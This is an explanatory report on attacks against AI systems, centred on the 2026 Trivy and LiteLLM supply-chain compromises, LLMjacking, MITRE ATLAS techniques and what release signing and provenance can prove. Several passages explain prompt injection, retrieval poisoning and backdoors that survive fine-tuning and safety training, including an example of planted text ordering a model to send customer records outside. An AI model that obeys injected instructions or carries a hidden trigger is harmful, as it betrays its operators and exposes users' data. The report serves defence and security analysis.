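# Attacks on AI systems themselves: compromised developer accounts, tampered data and hijacked computing power

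## What attackers can reach in an AI system

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to alter, take over or use without permission the system or something its makers built it from. This covers the data the model learns from, the software packages around it, the accounts used to publish the data and packages, and the paid computers that run the finished product. The subject is narrower than AI and crime in general because the AI system is the target, and the attack first harms its developers, its users or whoever pays its bills.

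Many attacks on AI systems are ordinary computer crime. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI is software and so inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including its reliance on components that other people wrote. AI development also adds dependencies, such as collected data and models from other firms. The AI supply chain is all the packages, build tools, model files and data that developers use to build an AI product.

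Attackers have so far found the software around a model easier to reach than the model itself. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals and state-backed groups in early 2026 had made no breakthrough against the core security logic of the leading models, and instead attacked the software that connects those models to other programs. Google sells such models, so its view of their resilience should be treated with some caution, but all the attacks on AI systems it describes used add-ons and code packages.

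### From training data to a paid request

An imaginary company sells insurers an assistant that answers questions about claims. It builds the assistant on a large language model that another developer has pretrained. In pretraining, the model learned general patterns of language by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text to make the best use of the computing power that goes into training it.

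Training data is too large for anyone to read, so developers gather it automatically from many sources on the internet. An outsider can tamper with it without breaking into anything. Some publishers of training data distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the original content.

The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the task. It might pay contractors to write good answers to claims questions and to rate the model's attempts. Each contractor can influence the product, and so can anyone who gets into the system that stores their work.

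Training produces a model file, which holds the parameters, also called weights. Our company downloaded its starting file from somebody else, and whoever prepared that file could have built a backdoor into it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove it. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

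The company's programmers build an application around the model, mostly from existing parts. They install these from package registries, which are public collections of software such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on, so the finished application contains code by people the company doesn't know. Each of those people publishes through a developer account, meaning any identity, human or automated, that can change or release software, models or data. A program acts as one of these accounts by presenting an access token, a secret string that stands for a logged-in account and carries its permissions. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.) Anyone who copies an access token can do whatever it permits until it expires or someone revokes it.

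When programmers finish a new version of the software, a release pipeline automatically tests, builds and publishes it. Nobody is there to type a password, so the pipeline needs its own stored secrets. An attacker who gets code to run inside the pipeline may be able to read those secrets, and may also be able to change what the company ships.

The assistant is now running, and a customer asks whether a burst pipe is covered. Before the model answers, the application searches the insurer's policy documents and adds the relevant passages to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone with permission to edit those documents can affect the answer without changing the model.

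The application sends the question and the passages to a cloud provider, which runs the model and charges by the token, usually at a higher price for output than for input. The application identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service. A valid key does not prove that the person holding it is its owner, so the provider bills the owner even when a thief uses it. Large cloud providers also issue identities to the people and programs that work in a customer's account. Each identity has a list of permissions, such as reading certain files, running a certain model or creating further identities. How much a thief gets from a stolen identity depends on that list.

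Companies that use several AI providers often put an AI gateway between their products and the providers. This software routes each request to a provider and holds the keys for all of them. It saves work but puts every key in one place, which is why the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, in March 2026 worried people well beyond its developers.

### The three targets

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers on generative AI by what they control. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, or the documents and web pages the model reads while it runs, or may have only query access, the ability to send the model requests. This taxonomy works well for attacks on a model's behaviour but is little help with stolen accounts, because a thief with a stolen API key has the same query access as a paying customer. Its index of attacks has no entry for such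 theft because adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems, which using a stolen key does not.

Asking what the attacker gains brings both sorts of attack under one scheme.

An attacker can reach users' machines through the **distribution path** (the accounts, registries and pipelines that deliver AI software). If he tampers with one package, the attacker's code runs on the machines of users who install it, with whatever permissions they gave the program. The code can then collect the passwords and keys it finds there.

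An attacker who can tamper with the **data** can influence what a model says or does. He may alter the material the model learns from (data poisoning) or plant text in sources that a finished model looks up (retrieval poisoning). The owner keeps the model, and it may behave normally most of the time, which is partly why the tampering is hard to notice.

An attacker who reaches the **computing power** can use it without changing any code or model. LLMjacking (from "LLM", for large language model, and "hijacking") means running AI models through someone else's account or servers without permission and at that person's expense. The attacker can use the models directly or sell access through a reseller, and the owner may learn of it only from the bill.

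Attackers can move from one target to another. Someone who takes over a package can steal API keys from the people who install it and then run models on their accounts. Code hidden in a model file can give an attacker access to the machine that loads it, and altered weights in the same file can let the attacker influence the model's answers.

### The MITRE ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), the standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It bases the catalogue on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Both separate tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting in or stealing credentials), from techniques, the methods used to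 achieve them. Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS covers poisoning a training set and copying a model by questioning it, as CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gave 66 techniques, not counting sub-techniques, for the September 2025 release; CyberDefenders put the May 2026 release at roughly 101. The increase is a poor measure of how fast attacks themselves are multiplying, because more people are now writing entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a joint project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase that helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a new procedure that makes it easier to submit them.

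More useful for judging evidence is the maturity grade that MITRE attaches to each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" stand above it, and correspond to the red-team demonstrations and the real attacks on which the catalogue rests. These are some of the grades in the July 2026 release of the data file from MITRE (2026):

| Technique in ATLAS | What the attacker does | Grade |
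|---|---|---|
| AI Software | Compromises or imitates a package that AI products use | Realized |
| Container Registry | Overwrites a stored, ready-to-run copy of a program that others will fetch | Demonstrated |
| Hardware | Tampers with the supply of chips and devices that run models | Feasible |
| Training Data Poisoning | Alters the data, labels or feedback used in training | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | Changes a model's weights to alter its behaviour | Demonstrated |
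| Valid Accounts | Gets in with existing passwords or API keys | Realized |
| AI Service Proxies | Uses a commercial service that resells access to models | Realized |
| Cost Harvesting | Drives up the victim's bill with wasteful requests | Feasible |

A grade shows what kind of evidence there is for a technique, not how often attackers use it. Package compromise and training-data poisoning share the top grade, but that doesn't mean they are equally common.

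### Neighbouring attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group divides its reporting into AI as a tool and AI as a target. In one example of AI as a tool, a criminal group planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system-administration program. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check, and Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the group find and exploit it. The intended victims were the program's users, and no AI system was harmed. The two categories overlap when a criminal steals access to a model and then uses it to attack somebody else. The theft falls within the subject of this report, but the later attack is a separate offence against a separate victim.

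Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input, often hidden in a document or web page, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because a language model does not receive instructions and data through separate channels. The attacker does not alter the model's training, which affects how long the damage lasts. MITRE describes injected prompts whose effects persist through a session, whereas poisoned training data may keep affecting the model after the data is no longer accessible.

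Prompt injection and poisoning are harder to tell apart in documents that a finished model looks up, because anyone with permission to edit those documents can do either. Adding an order to send customer records to an outside address to the insurer's policy file is prompt injection, while adding a false statement that the policy excludes burst pipes is retrieval poisoning, because the model treats the planted text as evidence and the text contains no command. Real attacks may well combine the two.

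An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely, even after the victim changes its passwords. In LLMjacking, the attacker uses the model through the victim's account and loses access once the victim closes every way in. Attackers can also copy a model more slowly by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Stolen access can help them do this. MITRE notes that services reselling AI access can support this kind of copying on a large scale, and that mixing traffic from many accounts makes it hard to detect and block.

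MITRE distinguishes resource hijacking from cost harvesting only by motive. A hijacker wants the computing power for his own purposes, as in LLMjacking, while a cost harvester wants the victim to lose money and has no use for the model's output. Both attacks can produce similar bills, but an attacker who only wants to run up costs may not need a stolen key, because he can send wasteful requests through the victim's public chatbot.

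### Two hard cases

An attacker can poison an AI package just to steal whatever passwords he can find, without any interest in AI. The LiteLLM compromise fits this description fairly well. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the criminal group TeamPCP planted a credential-stealing program in several software projects, including LiteLLM and Trivy, a security scanner with no special connection to AI. Google says TeamPCP took cloud keys and access tokens from the machines on which developers build their software, and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

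Whether an incident counts as an attack on an AI system depends on what the attacker compromised and what that gave him, regardless of his reasons. A defender rarely knows those reasons while the attack is under way, and has to replace the same keys either way. The component also affects the outcome, because an AI gateway holds keys to AI services whether or not the thief came for them. Google warns that the LiteLLM compromise could lead to considerable exposure of such keys. The break-in at Trivy falls outside the definition, except where credentials stolen through it give access to an AI product.

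Drawing the line here makes a rising count of attacks on AI software harder to interpret, because thieves of this sort favour whatever many developers install, and many now install AI packages. A rise may therefore reflect the software's popularity more than any new interest in AI among criminals.

In the other case, a thief steals a cloud account and runs AI models on it only because access to them sells well. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, an entry in an online database of AI threats, summarises an example that the security company Sysdig discovered. The intruders used stolen credentials to reach language models hosted in the cloud, quietly checked which models the account could use, and set up a relay that let other criminals use them. The models worked as their makers intended throughout. One could reasonably call this cloud fraud rather than an attack on AI, especially as thieves have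 long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency.

This case is included because the thieves were after the models. They searched for them in order to sell access. Defenders therefore also need to restrict permission to run models and monitor the number of tokens used. If the same intruders had also mined cryptocurrency on the account, that part of the loss would fall outside the definition, even though both would appear on the owner's bill.

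## How a stolen developer account reaches downstream users

An attacker who takes over a developer account, or copies one of its access tokens, can publish altered software under a name that users already trust. The package registry accepts the upload because the credentials are genuine. Many users' machines then fetch the new version automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it.

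Most malicious packages on PyPI have to attract their victims, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two account compromises of March 2026. Attackers usually publish them as new packages, often under a slight misspelling of a popular name (a typosquat). Screening is difficult because developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, but users can avoid typosquats by checking the spelling. That check doesn't protect them when an attacker has compromised the real package.

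In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as a component that a project keeps in its own registry, and the installer picks the attacker's copy over the project's. In December 2022 an attacker did this to the nightly (daily test) version of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. PyTorch's developers hosted a component called torchtriton themselves, and the attacker registered that name on the public registry PyPI, which required no access to any PyTorch account.

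Attackers can also exploit AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which nonexistent names an assistant tends to generate can register one and publish malware under it. The user has no real package to compare it with, but can still check who published it and how long it has existed.

An attacker who steals an established account gains the users and history of its packages, which a new package made for any of these tricks would lack. LiteLLM, the AI gateway that TeamPCP compromised in March 2026, had 15 to 20 million installations a week.

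### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that checks software for known weaknesses. Developers often run it in their release pipelines, where it may be able to read the pipeline's secrets.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, traces the break-in to late February. Attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's automation on GitHub, a website where developers store and collaborate on code, and took a privileged access token. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on March 1 and began credential rotation, which means replacing secrets and revoking the old ones so that stolen copies stop working. The team missed some secrets. It also did not revoke them all at once, according to the vulnerability record in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*. The rotation took several days, and an attacker with a working token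 could have used it to copy the new secrets as the team issued them.

On March 19 the attackers used Trivy's automated account to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4, through the project's own release process. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone with enough permission can move it. A pipeline that used the same tag as the day before therefore received different code. This code copied the pipeline's secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked normal to users. Aqua's team removed the malicious releases after about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published two more on March 22.

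LiteLLM's own pipeline ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses that made the attack possible (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install, so it could pick up a malicious one without anybody approving the change. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were long-lived secrets stored in environment variables, which are settings that programs on the same machine can read. The tests, security scans and publishing steps all shared one environment, so Trivy could read the publishing credentials even though it did not need them. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the job running the security tests had access to more than 230 secrets.

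It is less certain how the malicious scanner got in. Boost Security examined a sample of logs from that job between March 19 and 24, and in every one the pipeline had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. The malicious copy may have arrived another way, such as through a direct download or a Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of a program), possibly on a developer's own machine. The official advisory on the LiteLLM releases, reproduced in Openwall (2026), attributes them to a token exposed through Trivy but does not identify the route. Trivy is therefore the best explanation of how the attackers obtained the publishing credential, but they may not have obtained it through the unpinned copy in the test job.

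At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. The malware was in the gateway server code and ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8, which followed soon afterwards, included a file of a type that Python processes every time it starts. Once someone had installed this version, the malware ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

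The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to remote machines, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. According to an analysis by the security group Unit 42, described in The Hacker News (2026), it also read the environment variables that usually hold API keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Some people affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar names five other AI tools, including MLflow and CrewAI, that could install it as a dependency.

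The attackers had also taken over the chief executive's GitHub account. A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and about an hour later the attackers used the chief executive's account to close the warning. They then buried it under comments such as "Thanks for the tip!" Boost Security classed 293 of the 334 comments as such noise. It found that most of the accounts posting them were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, whose login details the attackers had probably stolen. Users who checked the page for news would have found the warning closed and filled with comments that appeared to come from satisfied users.

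### Two and a half hours on PyPI

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure many news reports repeated, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts it at about three hours. PyPI, which quarantined the package and holds the records, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. About half of that time passed before anyone reported the package to PyPI, and the rest before PyPI blocked it.

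Other evidence supports PyPI's figure. If the upload took place at 10:39, a 40-minute window would have closed at 11:19, half an hour before the public warning on GitHub. PyPI's timings put its first report at about 11:58, ten minutes after that warning, and the quarantine at about 13:11. The number of downloads also supports the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would amount to only 68,000 installations of any version in 40 minutes.

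The same figures give a rough idea of how many users had protected themselves. At 1,700 a minute, there would normally be about 258,000 installations in two and a half hours. The 119,000 downloads are 46 per cent of that, and PyPI concludes that between 40 and 50 per cent of installations were set to fetch the newest version. This estimate uses a weekly average, and the true rate on a Tuesday morning may have been different.

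### Exposure, theft and misuse

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because one company's pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day. In August 2026 several security firms published other totals. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of files that the malware had sent to the attackers. CloudSEK published a searchable list of organisations from a dataset it had obtained. A third estimate, from Resecurity, appears second-hand in Security Arsenal's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack (SANDCLOCK/TeamPCP)* (2026).

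| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions |
| About 434,000 | CloudSEK, in The Hacker News | Captured files and transfers of stolen data |
| 118,829 | Hudson Rock | Captures of data from pipeline machines that the firm could link to a company |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Company web domains linked to those captures |
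| Over 2,500 | CloudSEK, in The Hacker News | Organisations matched with high or medium confidence |
| 2,038 | Resecurity, in Security Arsenal | Code repositories with exposed credentials |

Some reports treated the largest number as a count of pipelines. For example, ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* describes the "potential exposure" of 434,000 pipelines. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the number is a count of files and transfers, that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a pipeline job, and that CloudSEK has not removed duplicates. A busy pipeline could account for many of the files.

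The two totals of about 2,500 organisations are probably not independent. Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files in its archive, almost the same number as CloudSEK, which suggests that both firms worked from the same stolen material. Both also sell threat intelligence, and a large breach is good publicity for that business.

It is also unclear how much of the material came through LiteLLM. Hudson Rock attributes it to machines that ran the malicious LiteLLM package. SOCRadar describes five days of collection that began with the compromise of the Trivy scanner, so some of the listed organisations may have run Trivy and never installed LiteLLM. The archive holds more than three times as many files as the number of downloads PyPI counted. This fits SOCRadar's account but doesn't prove it, because one installation of version 1.82.8 could have sent data several times.

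Matching the files to organisations is difficult too. In one case that Hudson Rock describes, the email address in a file pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner. CloudSEK gives its "high" rating only when an organisation's own domain appears among the evidence, and rates matches based on a repository's name no higher than "medium". It would not tell The Hacker News whether any of the organisations had disputed their inclusion.

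The files are better evidence than a list of downloads because they are data the attackers apparently took, but they don't show that anyone used a particular password to break in. In a statement quoted by CPO Magazine, CloudSEK calls its figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns against reading them as proof that every listed organisation was compromised.

Far fewer organisations have confirmed that attackers got into their systems. The Hacker News gives three examples. The security company Checkmarx reported that intruders used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the loss of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The third, Mercor, is the only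 one that attributes its breach to LiteLLM. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six well-known breaches to the campaign, but those links rest on reconstructions of the paths that attackers "likely" took.

### Mercor and the arrests

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and investors valued it at $10 billion. Mercor confirmed the incident and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM.

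Mercor gave more detail on June 25 in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts who work for it. An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data that included the experts' personal information. Mercor offered them two years of credit monitoring. In the letter, Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes Trivy. But LiteLLM remains the more likely source, because the intrusion began on the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases.

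Mercor's systems could also contain information about how AI companies train their models, which would be valuable to competitors. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta stopped working with Mercor afterwards, according to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database. Mercor's letter covers only personal information and doesn't address whether customers' datasets or project details were exposed.

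The intruder's access lasted almost six days, although PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. Anyone who installed either version has to replace every secret that the affected machine could reach, because passwords and keys the malware has already copied remain usable after LiteLLM is uninstalled. According to The Hacker News, the FBI warned in July that criminals connected with TeamPCP would probably keep using the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

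On August 26 police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in a joint operation with the FBI. Police allege that both belonged to TeamPCP, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The younger man faces eight charges, including unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* quotes an FBI official as saying the group's code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations". The security firms' totals, which are also estimates of possible victims, are more than twice as high.

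### Pinning, checksums and waiting

People who install packages can't prevent the theft of a publisher's account, but they can avoid installing a new release the moment it appears. The simplest way is exact version pinning, or requesting a specific version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6, instead of the newest. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because the project had pinned the packages that went into it.

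A team has to pin its indirect dependencies as well. A company might pin the version of its AI agent software and still receive the malicious LiteLLM, because the agent software was set to install the latest LiteLLM version. Pinning to a version label also fails if an attacker can move the label, as happened with Trivy's tags. Aqua Security advises developers to pin GitHub add-ons to a commit hash instead. The hash is a long string computed from a saved state of the code, so any change to the code produces a different hash. GitHub had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, so the badge did not indicate whether the code was safe.

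A developer can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package in the application, and the installer then rejects any downloaded file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the popular command pip freeze records names and versions but no checksums, so its output doesn't provide this protection.

Checksums would have added little to exact pinning in LiteLLM's case, because the attackers published new versions and left the old files alone. A developer who created a lock file at noon UTC on March 24 might even have recorded the checksum of the malicious version, and the installer would then have accepted that file as correct. A checksum can show that a file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the checksum, but the developer needs some other reason to think the file was safe at the time.

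Every team has to move to a newer version eventually, and a waiting period makes that less risky. The installer ignores any release younger than a chosen age, such as the three days in PyPI's example, which gives researchers and other users time to find problems. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours, and those of Telnyx, a communications package that attackers compromised in the same campaign, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that another malicious LiteLLM release, in October 2026, was on PyPI for under two hours. A one-day wait would have kept out all of these releases.

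Delaying the installation of new releases could also have stopped the attack at an earlier stage. Aqua withdrew Trivy 0.69.4 within hours, so a pipeline that held back new releases for a day would have skipped it. Dholakia and Jaff of LiteLLM now plan a waiting period for new versions of the packages in their own pipeline, along with stricter pinning. The altered Trivy tags would have been harder to catch this way, because the attackers copied the original dates onto the new code. A tool that relied on those dates would have treated code written that week as a release several years old.

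The main objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes. When a developer announces a flaw and publishes the repair, attackers can study both, and a user who waits three days to update stays vulnerable for those three days. PyPI acknowledges this drawback and recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that looks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default, and a developer can also override the wait manually. The exception helps only if the tool or the developer can identify that a release contains a security fix. It could also let in an attacker who disguises a malicious release as a security fix.

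Waiting to install a new release also depends on someone else checking it first. PyPI's 13 reports about LiteLLM came from concerned users, and if every user waited three days, fewer would come across malware by accident. Researchers who scan new packages don't have to wait, however, and reports from a group of them whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. For a package as closely watched as LiteLLM, waiting a day or more, with an exception for security fixes, seems worthwhile. An obscure package may have nobody examining it, so three days could pass without anyone noticing a problem.

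## What a signed and verified release proves

Publishers can also protect their releases and give users evidence that a release is genuine. LiteLLM adopted several such safeguards after the March attack, but on October 21, 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM's release pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

### What each safeguard certifies

A publisher digitally signs a file by computing its hash and combining the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not what the file does or whether the signer had the right to use the key.

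A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a file was built and from what source. It typically includes the file's hash and identifies the workflow (the script of automated steps) that produced the file and the code repository from which the workflow ran. The best-known standard for these records is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Users still have to know which repository and workflow to expect, because an accurate record can show that a file came from the wrong ones.

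Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent upload credential that a thief could copy. The project's maintainers tell the package registry which workflow may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to the registry, which issues a credential that expires within minutes. This shows that the named workflow uploaded the file, but anyone who can rewrite the workflow can also publish.

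Branch protection is a GitHub rule that blocks unreviewed changes to a chosen branch, such as the main version of the code, or stops people from overwriting its history. It is good evidence of review only if nobody has switched it off. Two-person approval requires one account to start a release and a different account to confirm it, so it shows that two accounts took part, but not necessarily two people.

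These safeguards do not prove that a release is safe. Even if the project signed the release, its pipeline built it from the project's source code, and two of its engineers approved it, both engineers could have missed a flaw in the code. The LiteLLM attacker did not have to rely on a missed flaw. The signature and the pipeline were genuine, but the source code was not the project's and no engineer had approved the release.

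LiteLLM was a reasonably careful publisher by open-source standards. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German news report, the company had moved its releases to a private repository after March and adopted trusted publishing. It also signed its Docker images, made their version tags unchangeable, and allowed publishing only from an account tied to one laptop in the office.

### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

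LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was wrong in important respects. Help Net Security reported that, on the day of the attack, the company believed the attacker had broken into an internal copy of its gateway, probably through a recently patched flaw, and found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs. LiteLLM now treats the root-cause analysis it published on October 23 as the authoritative account.

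On May 27, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key into a public repository, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The key opened the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). The team quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file's entry in the repository's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, which still worked when an attacker used it on October 10.

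The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. That takes few permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. The attacker could use it to change any repository in the organisation. The attacker then ran jobs in two of the repositories to extract two engineers' tokens, and deleted the job records minutes later. The jobs ran from throwaway branches, which branch protection doesn't normally cover.

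A company that followed the first account of the attack, before it was corrected, would have patched its gateway and removed secrets from its logs, but neither step would have disabled the master key. Both steps are still worth taking. LiteLLM has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, put a user's GitHub token into text that a gateway may log, and in March it reported a bug of its own that could write API keys to logs.

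LiteLLM was investigating its own failure, and the attacker had deleted some of the evidence. The company nevertheless says that it can state the sequence of events with confidence. The release itself came eleven days after the theft of the owner's token, and these are the times for October 21 that The Hacker News gives from LiteLLM's analysis:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
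| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the malicious Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The last affected tags on Docker Hub, a public store of images, are gone or lead to clean images |

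### A genuine signature from the real pipeline

LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The Docker image should therefore have passed a signature check, and servers set to reject unsigned images would have accepted it.

In its *Docker Image Security Guide*, LiteLLM now explains that verification identifies who signed an image. The company replaced its signing key on October 23 and tells users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. Users therefore also need to know when an image was published to judge a signature made with the old key.

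Since November 15, LiteLLM has used keyless signing. For each release, the public signing service Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate in the name of LiteLLM's release workflow, and a public log records the signature. This protects against the theft of a stored key, which a thief could use to sign files on any computer until users stopped trusting the key.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October attack. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker switched off branch protection and overwrote the workflow. If the attacker did this on the main branch, the certificate would have carried the same name that LiteLLM tells users to look for. The public log would have been more useful afterwards, because the attacker could not have deleted the entry there along with the other records.

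When a project signs with a stored key, users also need a reliable way to obtain the matching public key. Before October, LiteLLM offered two ways, described in *Verify Docker Image Signature*. Users could fetch the key by commit hash or through a release tag, which was easier to read but depended on GitHub's tag protection rules. Someone with owner permissions might have been able to disable those rules and substitute another key. The October attacker had no reason to replace the key, because the pipeline signed the malicious image with the real one.

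Trusted publishing made it harder to bypass the pipeline, as the March attackers had done. The October attacker went through GitHub and used several accounts, which left investigators more evidence. But trusted publishing also allowed anyone who controlled the workflow to publish, and an organisation owner could control the workflow.

Google's *Release Engineering* describes separate permissions, in the company's own releases, for approving source code changes, specifying the steps of a release and creating a new release. LiteLLM's office laptop protected the creation of releases, but the release steps were behind branch protection, which the attacker could override with the owner's token.

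### One hyphen in the repository's name

LiteLLM's source code is in the GitHub repository BerriAI/litellm, but the attacker made the pipeline take its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead. According to IT-Administrator, the official source code for version 1.107.0 doesn't contain the malware, so a user who read it on GitHub before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog about the March attack, had already warned about the risk of distributed packages that don't match their source.

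Help Net Security reports that the Docker image's build records contained the lookalike's name. A program that compared this name with the correct one would have rejected the release, but a person could easily have overlooked the hyphen.

It is less clear that a formal provenance attestation would have helped. LiteLLM listed SLSA provenance among its next steps when it announced its new pipeline after the March attack. It said attestations would let users verify that a release came from LiteLLM and would prevent silent changes after publication. But version 1.107.0 came from LiteLLM's pipeline, and the attacker had no need to change it after publication.

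An attestation can expose this kind of substitution only if it records which source code went into the build and the attacker cannot choose what it records. LiteLLM runs its releases from a repository called project-releaser, separate from the one that holds its source code, so an attestation that listed only project-releaser would have looked normal. If the workflow supplied the name of the source, an attacker who had rewritten the workflow could supply the right name. LiteLLM's keyless signatures have a similar limit, because the certificate identifies the release workflow but not the repository whose code the workflow packaged.

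A project can avoid relying on such records by building the package a second time. If the build is reproducible, an independent machine building from the official source will produce an identical file, and a difference suggests somebody changed the source or the build. This takes more work when software contains compiled parts, which can differ between systems. The security company Socket found that the malicious LiteLLM release came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, according to Help Net Security. A project with a similar set of builds would have to reproduce all of them.

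### Two accounts and one intruder

LiteLLM normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, it let any two engineers start and approve a release between them because it wanted to publish more often for a while. According to IT-Administrator, two engineers were to deliver bug fixes for older versions to customers every day.

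By then the attacker had tokens for three accounts. Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one account to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete the records. The approval appeared on GitHub as a second engineer's, though that engineer had not given it.

Two-person approval is valuable because an intruder should have to compromise each person separately. If the chance of stealing any one engineer's token is 1 in 100 and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is 1 in 10,000. At LiteLLM the thefts were far from independent. The attacker used the owner's token to extract the other two, so the second approval added little protection.

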